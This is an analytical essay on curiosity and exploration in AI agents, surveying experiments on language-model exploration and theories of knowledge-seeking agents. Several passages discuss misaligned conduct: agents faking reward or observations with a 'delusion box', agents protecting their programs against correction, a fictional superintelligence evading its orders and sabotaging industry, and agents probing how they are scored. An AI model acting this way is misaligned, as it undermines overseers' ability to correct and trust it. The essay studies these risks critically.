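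Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why language models soon stop trying new options, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. After about ten presses, the models had almost stopped trying new buttons.

The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, which in its usual form scores each button as

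average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number on that button. After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.6 over 10 presses scores 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37. One that paid 0.3 on its only press scores 0.3 + 2.45 = 2.75, so the rule tries that one again. The model's written calculation picked out the right button 87 percent of the time. But even when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases it pressed the most promising of the buttons it had already tried.

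Judged by the value of information, a player with few presses left should leave some buttons untried. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had lost less than the upper-confidence rule after 50 presses, because the rule had not yet had time to benefit from its exploring. But the rule did better with ten buttons, so in that case the models stopped trying new buttons too early.

Making the model try every button once at the start helped most, and brought the largest model close to the rule's performance. The models could use information well once they had it. Reward training raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 points, and a bonus for untried buttons raised it further, from 50 to 70 percent. Training the same model on recordings of the rule's play brought it about level with the rule. So a model that explored poorly by itself could learn to explore from data it was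 given.

### Games that come without instructions

These experiments used models that are now old, small or both. A harder test of recent models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that "humans can solve 100 percent" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though perhaps no single person solved them all.

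The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level it is

min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

where the human figure comes from the middle of the range among people who completed the level. (The paper's text describes the maximum as 115 percent, but 1.15 squared is 132 percent.) Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels that each take a person 20 actions, and an agent completes three of them.

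| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 80 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 4 | not completed | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1875, or about 1.69, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 11 percent. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40 percent. An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. An action used to find out what a key does counts as much as one used to win, so the best strategy is to explore no more than necessary.

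At the release in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the newer model had scored 30.16 percent by July 24. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent on another harness, the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations.

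| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did well at every level of effort when its earlier reasoning was preserved, so its weaker performance on the Standard harness was apparently due mostly to memory. OpenAI had already reported a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With its reasoning retained and long conversations compressed, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

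Some reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, still a very large jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings open to every customer but not software built for the benchmark. The distinction matters because hand-made software can bring in its designers' knowledge of the games. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

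The March scores are also poor evidence that models could not explore. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that follow the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as text allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared all their levels without being told the rules, although its preview version had scored 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The text games are not exact copies, and the public games are easier than the private ones behind the official scores, but much of the difficulty may still have been in reading the grid.

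By September, the best agent explored more efficiently than most people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

None of this shows that Astra wanted to know how the games worked. In its paper, the foundation expects a player to find its target through "its own intrinsic drive" and clues in the game, but its instructions to the models include "Your goal is to win". A planner with that goal and no interest in knowledge would explore too, because it can't win without learning the rules. The scores also don't show how OpenAI trained Astra, so they can't establish whether a reward for novelty helped make it a good explorer.

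### The argument that sampling is not curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents are not curious. In 1991, their co-author Schmidhuber proposed rewards for prediction error and for its reduction. They start from the fact that a trained language model is a fixed function that turns input text into probabilities for the next token. Software can choose tokens more randomly, generate many answers and keep the best, or add documents for the model to read. These methods change the function's input or how the software uses its output, but running an experiment leaves the function itself unchanged.

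They call an agent "curious" only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and its predictions must improve during the task because of what it observes. It must choose actions partly for the improvement it expects from them, and it must keep that improvement after the observations are no longer in the limited text the model can read at once. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate.

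Their example is an agent that studies a new material. The agent is curious if it works out what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative one, revises its hypotheses and uses them to pick the next experiment. An agent that thinks up various hypotheses, tests them in any order and records the failures is only sampling.

The distinction exposes a weakness in CDE, the method that rewards a model for answers it finds surprising. That bonus measures how unusual the model's own text is, and a model can produce unusual text without learning anything about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues also show that the conditions can be met. A system called WorldLLM meets all four without changing the language model's parameters. It writes down hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results come in, and looks for situations that they predict badly.

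One reply is that a language model already learns during a task, because each observation it reads can improve its later predictions. Rentschler and Roberts's lever agent explored in this way with fixed parameters. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that such learning can meet their first two conditions, but they say it fails the third, because the task reward and the accumulated text drive the agent's actions, and the fourth, because what the agent has learned is lost when the text ends.

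Astra's play makes the first of those claims hard to accept as a general rule. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in nearly every level of unfamiliar games, and it could hardly have done so without choosing some actions for what they would reveal. It also kept compact notes on each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what it saw. This behavior looks much like that of the second agent in the example of the new material.

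Amnesia gives another reason to doubt the condition about memory. A person with severe amnesia may ask what is behind a door, go and look, and forget the answer within minutes. Most people would say this person was curious and had a bad memory. Lasting knowledge seems more important for doing research than for merely wanting to know something.

The four conditions also don't distinguish a curiosity drive from a derived motive. The agent that picks the most informative experiment may care only about selling the material. Amayuelas and colleagues come closer to distinguishing them with a behavioural test. The experimenter offers the agent actions that are about equally useful for the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. If that preference comes from a curiosity drive, it should disappear when the experimenter switches off the intrinsic signal.

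The first half of this resembles the removal test, provided that the experimenter also rules out any later use for the information. The second half works only if the agent has a separate signal that someone can switch off. A bonus in a training program can be such a signal, but a finished language model may not have one. When a system's workings are hidden, the group recommends concluding only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, which is more cautious than their paper's title.

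### Useful information that agents pass by

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they find useful information that their task didn't tell them to look for. The researchers put the full solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. On two benchmarks, this was a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder. On the third, AppWorld, it was a command that, according to its description, "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers ran each task ten times and counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or used it.

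| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, jobs on a command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld, everyday jobs such as email | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, saw the description in AppWorld in 97.54 percent of runs and called the command in 0.53 percent. On Terminal-Bench, the same model normally completed 44.5 percent of tasks. With the solutions in place, it completed only 55.9 percent, although looking at the file would have taken one command and could have made success nearly certain.

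More reasoning made agents more likely to use solutions they had seen. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so 18 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 46 percent at high effort. Instructions to explore also helped, and they raised scores even on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Agents given a special tool for editing files completed more tasks but investigated less, perhaps because they began editing before they had looked around.

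Training also affected how often agents used the planted solutions. The researchers trained one version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set. In AppWorld with planted solutions, the AppWorld-trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2 against 34.5 percent) but used the solution less often (3.7 against 6.3 percent). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved more of the tasks (69.0 against 65.8 percent). Practice on one kind of task seems to have taught the AppWorld-trained version a routine that it seldom changed in response to unexpected information.

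An agent might also leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating, or because it suspects a trick. If these concerns were the main reason, an agent would probably use the solution less when it thought longer, but gpt-oss-120b used it more. That weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

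Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", but these agents lacked something more basic than a love of knowledge. The solution was useful for the task they already had, so an agent with Yudkowsky's derived motive, and no interest in learning for its own sake, would have looked at it. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to want mainly to understand how they were scored, which is useful knowledge for any system trained to get high scores.

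### Agents without a task

An agent with no task has no obvious use for information, so whatever it looks up might reveal a drive to learn. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. In each run, the software called the model ten times, including the model's earlier messages and reasoning each time. The agent could store notes and send questions to a human operator, who replied but usually did not start a conversation. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

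| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Theorized about its own nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One run of o3 set itself the goal of building "a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". It chose the topic of how ants find routes, invented a variation on an algorithm based on this behavior, and wrote a program to test the idea, though it could not run the program. One run of Gemini predicted that its next action would be to write to the operator. It read its notes instead and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result".

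These agents look curious, but their instructions told them to be. The prompt said they had no task and could do what they wanted, but it also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The software called the model again after every reply, so the model had no way to stop. Szeider describes the agents' behaviour as spontaneous, but at most their choice of subject was.

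The agents also had very little to discover, because they had no internet access and could not run programs. Apart from the results of their own actions, their only source of new information was the operator. The o3 agents, which always chose a project, sent the operator less than one message per run on average. They were mostly rearranging what pretraining had already taught them. No agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, such as a library, though a system with a strong wish to learn might well have.

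Some differences between models are striking, such as GPT-5 and o3 producing a project in all six of their runs. But each model had only three runs, and Szeider describes no rules or independent raters for sorting runs into patterns. The six runs of GPT-5 and Grok 4 also used a randomness setting of zero, which would make a model's runs more alike.

A better experiment would tell some agents to explore, tell others to rest, and say nothing about either to a third group. It would let agents end the run. It would also offer them new information that served no purpose, with no penalty for some agents and a small penalty for others. An agent that kept seeking the information despite the penalty, when it could have stopped, would be much better evidence for a curiosity drive than an essay on ants.

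### What a model says about its own interest

The agents in Szeider's runs often wrote about their feelings, reporting excitement at a discovery and a sense of accomplishment. Szeider then asked the models to rate their own experience on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). The scale covers experience in general, not the enjoyment of learning, but the results bear on any report a model makes about its inner life.

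At this point, Szeider also had a new model take over another's record of ten cycles and answer the question about itself as if the record were its own. Grok gave itself 1.0 on average after its own runs, and 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4. The rating from o3 rose from 1.0 to 5.3 in the same way. A rating that changes this much with the preceding text can't measure a stable feature of the model that gives it. Models that read the same text also disagreed. After the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5 gave itself 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself 7.3. This counts against the reply that the text itself changes what a model experiences, because the two models should then roughly agree.

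Such reports most likely come from human writing, and Szeider attributes the agents' self-descriptions to it. A prompt about free exploration is likely to lead a model to write about the pleasure of discovery the way people do.

Developers also train models to come across as curious. Anthropic names curiosity among the traits it hopes its Claude models will have, in a constitution it publishes for them. In one method the company has described for training such traits, the model writes messages that give it a chance to show the trait, answers each in several ways, and ranks the answers by how well they fit a description of the trait. Further training makes answers like the top-ranked ones more likely. This rewards text that fits a curious character, which a model can produce without finding anything out.

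A model can say it is interested in something without giving anything up, so the statement alone can't pass or fail the removal test. The experimenter has to compare it with a choice. Suppose a model says that it would love to know how a certain game works. The experimenter could offer it two tasks with equal rewards, one of which also reveals the game's rules, and make clear that it will never play the game. The next step would be to slightly lower the reward for the task that reveals the rules. If the model stops choosing that task but still describes its fascination, we can't use the description to tell what it seeks. Gemma's behaviour with the buttons is a reason for caution, since the model could write down the right choice and then make another.

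A model might also pass this test, since character training could in principle affect what an agent does as well as what it writes. A model that kept giving something up to get useless facts would have acquired a curiosity drive, or a habit that continues after the rewards stop, whatever it felt. A trait can be real even if developers trained it on purpose, just as a child whose parents encouraged her to ask questions may really want the answers.

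A language model's talk of being interested is still weak evidence of interest, because the model learns the words in pretraining, before it has explored anything. People also learn from others how to talk about being interested, and nobody concludes that their interest is an imitation. But infants explore long before they can describe it, so the words have something to refer to once they learn them.

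## Machines whose final goal is knowledge

None of the experiments so far produced a machine that clearly values knowledge for its own sake, but people have imagined how such machines would behave. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), Emlyn O'Regan wrote from the point of view of a superintelligence. Its makers first tried giving young AIs the motive of being friendly and working hard for humans, but none of those designs got as far as an insect's brain. Telling the programs to become more intelligent confused them, because they had no idea what intelligence was. The first motive that worked was "Satisfy curiosity", with a built-in reward for doing so.

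The superintelligence learns enough to take the world apart and rebuild it as a cube, then gets bored. It decides that it needs a bigger brain and can build one from the Earth's matter, since people have turned little of it into computers. But it has orders to be friendly and not to modify people. It gets around these orders by experimenting on uploads, copies of people's minds that run on computers, which it has decided aren't really human. It uses the experiments to develop a marketing campaign that will make everyone else want to live in virtual reality. It then sabotages industry so that the Earth's surface will become unlivable in about six months, and opens shops where people can upload themselves.

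Pretraining has since shown that a young AI can get started without curiosity. But a machine with curiosity as its final goal might want the resources people depend on, however it got started. Yudkowsky's answer, that curiosity can be a subgoal of friendliness, gives designers an alternative to O'Regan's machine but doesn't make that machine safer.

### An agent whose only payoff is information

Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, gave the idea an exact form in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). His agent needs no teacher, and its goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. It is an ideal planner like AIXI, but it has no interest in rewards. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), define its utility as

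u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total starting probability of all the worlds that could have produced those observations. The lower this total, the more possibilities the agent has ruled out.

Suppose there are four possible worlds, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent can open one of three doors.

| Door | What is behind it | Expected remaining probability | Expected utility |
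|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a wall in every world | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Middle | a lamp in the 0.1 world, a wall in the others | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | −0.82 |
| Right | a lamp in the 0.4 and 0.1 worlds, a wall in the others | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | −0.50 |

The agent opens the right-hand door because that splits the possibilities most evenly. It would do so even if the left-hand door led to food or points, because its utility includes neither. It therefore passes the removal test by definition. It would also abandon a source that returned only blank pages, unlike the agent that kept looking things up out of habit. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau pointed out that this agent never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its goal.

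The 2011 definition works only in worlds without chance events. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the agent's history, so ten tosses reduce it to less than a thousandth, although the agent has learned nothing about how the world works. Orseau acknowledged that his agent might watch a detuned television forever. Orseau and colleagues (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by measuring how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

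information gain = Σ w(world | new history) × log₂ [w(world | new history) / w(world | old history)]

where w is the probability the agent gives to a world, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. Tossing a coin that the agent already knows to be fair changes none of these probabilities, so the gain is zero. An observation that decides between two equally likely worlds gains one bit. Orseau and colleagues showed that this agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

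*AIXIjs* (2017) notes that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the set of possible worlds and their starting probabilities. A bad choice would probably harm a knowledge-seeker less than it harmed AIXI. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI obeyed a pointless rule to avoid a threatened loss of reward. A knowledge-seeker doesn't value reward, and breaking the rule would show it whether the threat was real. If it starts by giving the threat a probability of 10/11, finding out is worth up to 0.44 bits. It would probably break the rule once it had nothing better to learn.

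A knowledge-seeker can also run out of things to learn. The four worlds behind the doors contain about 1.85 bits of uncertainty. Once the agent has resolved all of it, every action has the same value, which is something like the boredom of O'Regan's machine. But Orseau's agent wouldn't want the Earth's matter for a bigger brain, because it is defined as having unlimited computing power. A real machine that approximated it would have limited computing power, so it would share O'Regan's machine's reason to want more.

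### A device for faking observations

Ring and Orseau asked what four ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a device between the world and an agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box. The program can replace the input from the world with any other input.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | the reward in its observations | shows itself the highest reward |
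| Goal-seeker | observing that it has reached a set goal, the sooner the better | shows itself the goal |
| Predictor | correct predictions of its next observation | shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | what it knows about its world | does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement learner will use the box without being certain that it works. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box working, which is 67 percent when r is 0.5. The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

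The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box because it wrote the program and can already predict the output, so seeing that output rules out no possibilities about the world outside. A student can forge an exam grade but can't learn Roman history by rereading a page he made up. Orseau told Muehlhauser in their interview that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake this way, though he wasn't completely sure.

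Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't fully prove it, and their argument is about a version of the agent that already knows how its world works. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau also conceded that one could call the 2011 agent's attraction to noise a kind of self-delusion. The result doesn't apply to the game-playing programs that received a novelty bonus. A program that came to value its bonus would be a reinforcement learner and could fake the bonus if it had the means.

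Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' own programs. A reinforcement learner with the box already gets the maximum reward, so the only threat to it is a change to its program. Under simple conditions, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeker must also protect its program to keep learning, but survival alone isn't enough, because it gains nothing unless it learns.

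They conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best of the four designs for a general AI. That is reasonable if the aim is an agent that does what its definition says. But the definition doesn't mention people, and an agent that protects its program has a reason to resist its makers' attempts to correct it.

### An agent that must try everything

Exploration can also destroy the agent. BayesExp, one of the remedies for AIXI's failure to explore, alternates between periods of seeking knowledge and periods of pursuing reward. It explores enough to be "asymptotically optimal", which means roughly that in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. This standard is modest, because an agent that falls into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the pit.

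Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will almost certainly be destroyed or "incapacitated" eventually. Their main assumption is that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

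The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has opened a certain hatch five times and got nothing. In some possible world that has matched the real one so far, the sixth opening brings maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell which of the two worlds it is in, and if it never opens the hatch again, it will forever fall short of the best possible result in the second one. To be optimal in every world, it has to open the hatch a sixth time. The same reasoning applies to a seventh opening, and so on for as long as it keeps getting the chance.

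If the agent has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself at each opportunity, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 opportunities and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid destruction only if it stops getting these opportunities, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by "incapacitated". They argue that a real-world agent could lose such opportunities only by losing a great deal of its freedom, and note that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. The word may be too strong in some cases, since an agent might still be able to do a lot after its keepers had removed every fatal hazard.

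A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so it can stop exploring. In one example, a lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking the date is as likely to come as not. At the start, trying the second lever once is worth 0.59 on average, and ignoring it is worth 0.50. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, even if the rewards are about to begin. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable because exploring can be dangerous. For example, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and it was sensible not to test this.

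The theorem concerns agents that pursue reward, so it does not directly apply to an agent that seeks only knowledge. Orseau and colleagues showed that their corrected agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. But an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one, and a curious agent is drawn to places it knows little about.

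The theorem also covers events other than the agent's destruction. Any event that stays within the agent's power will eventually happen. If an agent of this kind could start an epidemic, it would sooner or later either start one or lose the ability to. People therefore have as much reason as the agent to worry about its exploration.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's action, either about the world or about how the mentor acts. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers falls to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well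 as the mentor, provided that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers and that Mentee doesn't plan further and further ahead as time passes.

They tested Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with sources of reward and with traps that cost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

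The method makes exploration only as safe as the mentor. Mentee can also destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen. A human mentor of a very capable machine might not recognize every danger, though Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar.

Mentee combines two of the alternatives in the Extropians debate. It decides when it needs new experience, as an agent that seeks knowledge would, but someone else chooses that experience. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

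### The claim that curiosity makes a machine safe

Some people have hoped that a curious machine would treat humans well without a mentor. Loosemore imagined a new AI that examines its own design and finds only curiosity, with no morality or compassion. It understands that its pleasure in learning comes from a module its designers installed, and that it could install other modules. Because it is curious, it wonders what other motives would be like.

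According to Loosemore, the AI would notice that some motives, such as a passion for making paperclips, could take it over so completely that it wiped out sentient life, which is rare in the universe. Indifference would be dangerous too, because an indifferent AI might destroy sentient life through neglect. Compassion would prevent this by limiting all the AI's later experiments on itself. Loosemore expected the AI to choose compassion, partly because sentient beings had produced its own mind, but he described this preference as a slight inclination, not a law of nature. He also expected the AI to shut down all rival AIs until it could make them compassionate.

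The argument doesn't explain why the AI would care that sentient life is rare. Loosemore says the AI has no criteria either way, and self-knowledge alone can produce a wish to change. His evidence is that he sometimes shouts at his son, regrets it, and would switch off his anger if he could. But that wish probably comes from his love for his son. A father who cared only about winning arguments could understand his anger just as well and decide to keep it. A machine that valued only knowledge would presumably judge a new motive by how much it would learn with that motive, and compassion would rule out some experiments.

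When Elon Musk presented his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he suggested that curiosity could make an AI safe without programmed morality, according to a Reuters report relayed by Dezeen. He said "a maximally curious AI" would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023).

He gave a longer version in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison (*Elon Musk*, Dwarkesh Podcast). xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that anything with this aim has to be curious and has to exist, so it will want more intelligence of more kinds. He thinks it will also want to find out what becomes of humanity, and that wiping people out would be "much less interesting" than watching them flourish. He doesn't expect people to control machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, so he thinks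 people's safety depends on the machines' values. He added that these were "only probabilities" and that an AI might not adhere to the mission.

### Interesting compared with what?

Soares replies that keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Patel made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When Musk said that people are more interesting than rocks, Patel answered that they are less interesting than what a machine could turn them into. When Musk said that many copies of one robot would be dull, Patel suggested that the machine could build a million different kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives, while a machine that maximizes something would compare it with every alternative.

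Suppose the machine could learn 1 new fact a day from a planet of rocks, 100 from a planet of people living as they please, and 10,000 from a planet covered in experiments it designed. A maximally curious machine would choose the experiments, though Musk is right that it would prefer the people to the rocks.

Musk's best reply is that eliminating humanity would gain the machine very little material and lose it a great deal of information. A knowledge-seeker has a reason to keep a source it hasn't finished studying, especially one it could never replace. A machine that controlled a galaxy would give up almost nothing by keeping the Earth intact. But while it was still confined to the Earth, it would give up most of the matter within reach by leaving the planet to people, and O'Regan's machine made its decision at this stage. That machine intended to preserve people, as uploads. Scans of people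 or a small captive population might also preserve much of the information.

Even a machine that kept people alive and undisturbed would have only a temporary reason to do so. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) analyses agents that count only the information they receive by the end of a fixed lifetime. On its last day, such an agent has no reason to spare anything if taking it apart would yield information.

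Being interesting to the machine would not guarantee people good treatment either. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* suggests that the machine might be curious about the effects of different torture methods. Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy life in a world that an AI had arranged to make them as interesting as possible. In the interview, Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it, and Musk replied that humans have created protected zones for them. But people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, which curiosity explains better than it does the protected zones.

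*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* claims that making a machine maximally curious is essentially as difficult as giving it good values. In the interview, Musk proposed making xAI's model Grok say what is correct, testing its designs against physical reality, and building tools that trace its errors. These steps might well make a model more accurate. But a model rewarded for designing a rocket that flies is rewarded for a result, and it need not value knowledge for its own sake. Patel also pointed out that Nazi and Soviet physicists discovered real physics, so good science doesn't guarantee good aims.

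### Curiosity as a competing goal

Designers could give a machine concern for people as well as curiosity. A commenter on a dialogue with Soares thinks this would still be worse than concern alone. He believes a curiosity drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning and so helps make a machine capable. But he thinks it harms alignment, the match between what the machine pursues and what people want from it, because the machine may satisfy its curiosity at their expense. He imagines an AI that finds him in a burning house and is torn between saving him and seeing how people behave when on fire.

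The conflict follows from giving information any final value. Suppose the machine values a person's life at 1,000 and each new fact at 1. It will let the person die to learn 1,001 facts. If it values each fact at only 0.001, it will still let the person die to learn just over a million. A machine with only a derived motive to learn values information only for what it adds to people's welfare, so it would let someone die to learn something only if it expected the knowledge to do more good than the person's survival.

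Another reader argued that an AI needs curiosity to consider every way of saving someone from a fire, and that without it the AI might overlook a hose. The commenter replied that this concerns how well the AI carries out a rescue, not whether it wants to attempt one. He said a sufficiently capable AI would look for a hose because it wanted the person to live. He compared this to reading an extremely boring book, even though his curiosity pulls him away from it, because the book will help with something he really wants to do.

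He therefore thinks that designers could plausibly switch the drive off once the machine is intelligent enough to seek information as a means to other goals. His claim that the machine needs the drive early on is less certain, because novelty bonuses have had mixed results and pretraining has succeeded. Switching the drive off could also be difficult if the machine had come to value knowledge for its own sake, since it would then have reason to protect its program. Designers would have to remove the drive before the machine could stop them.
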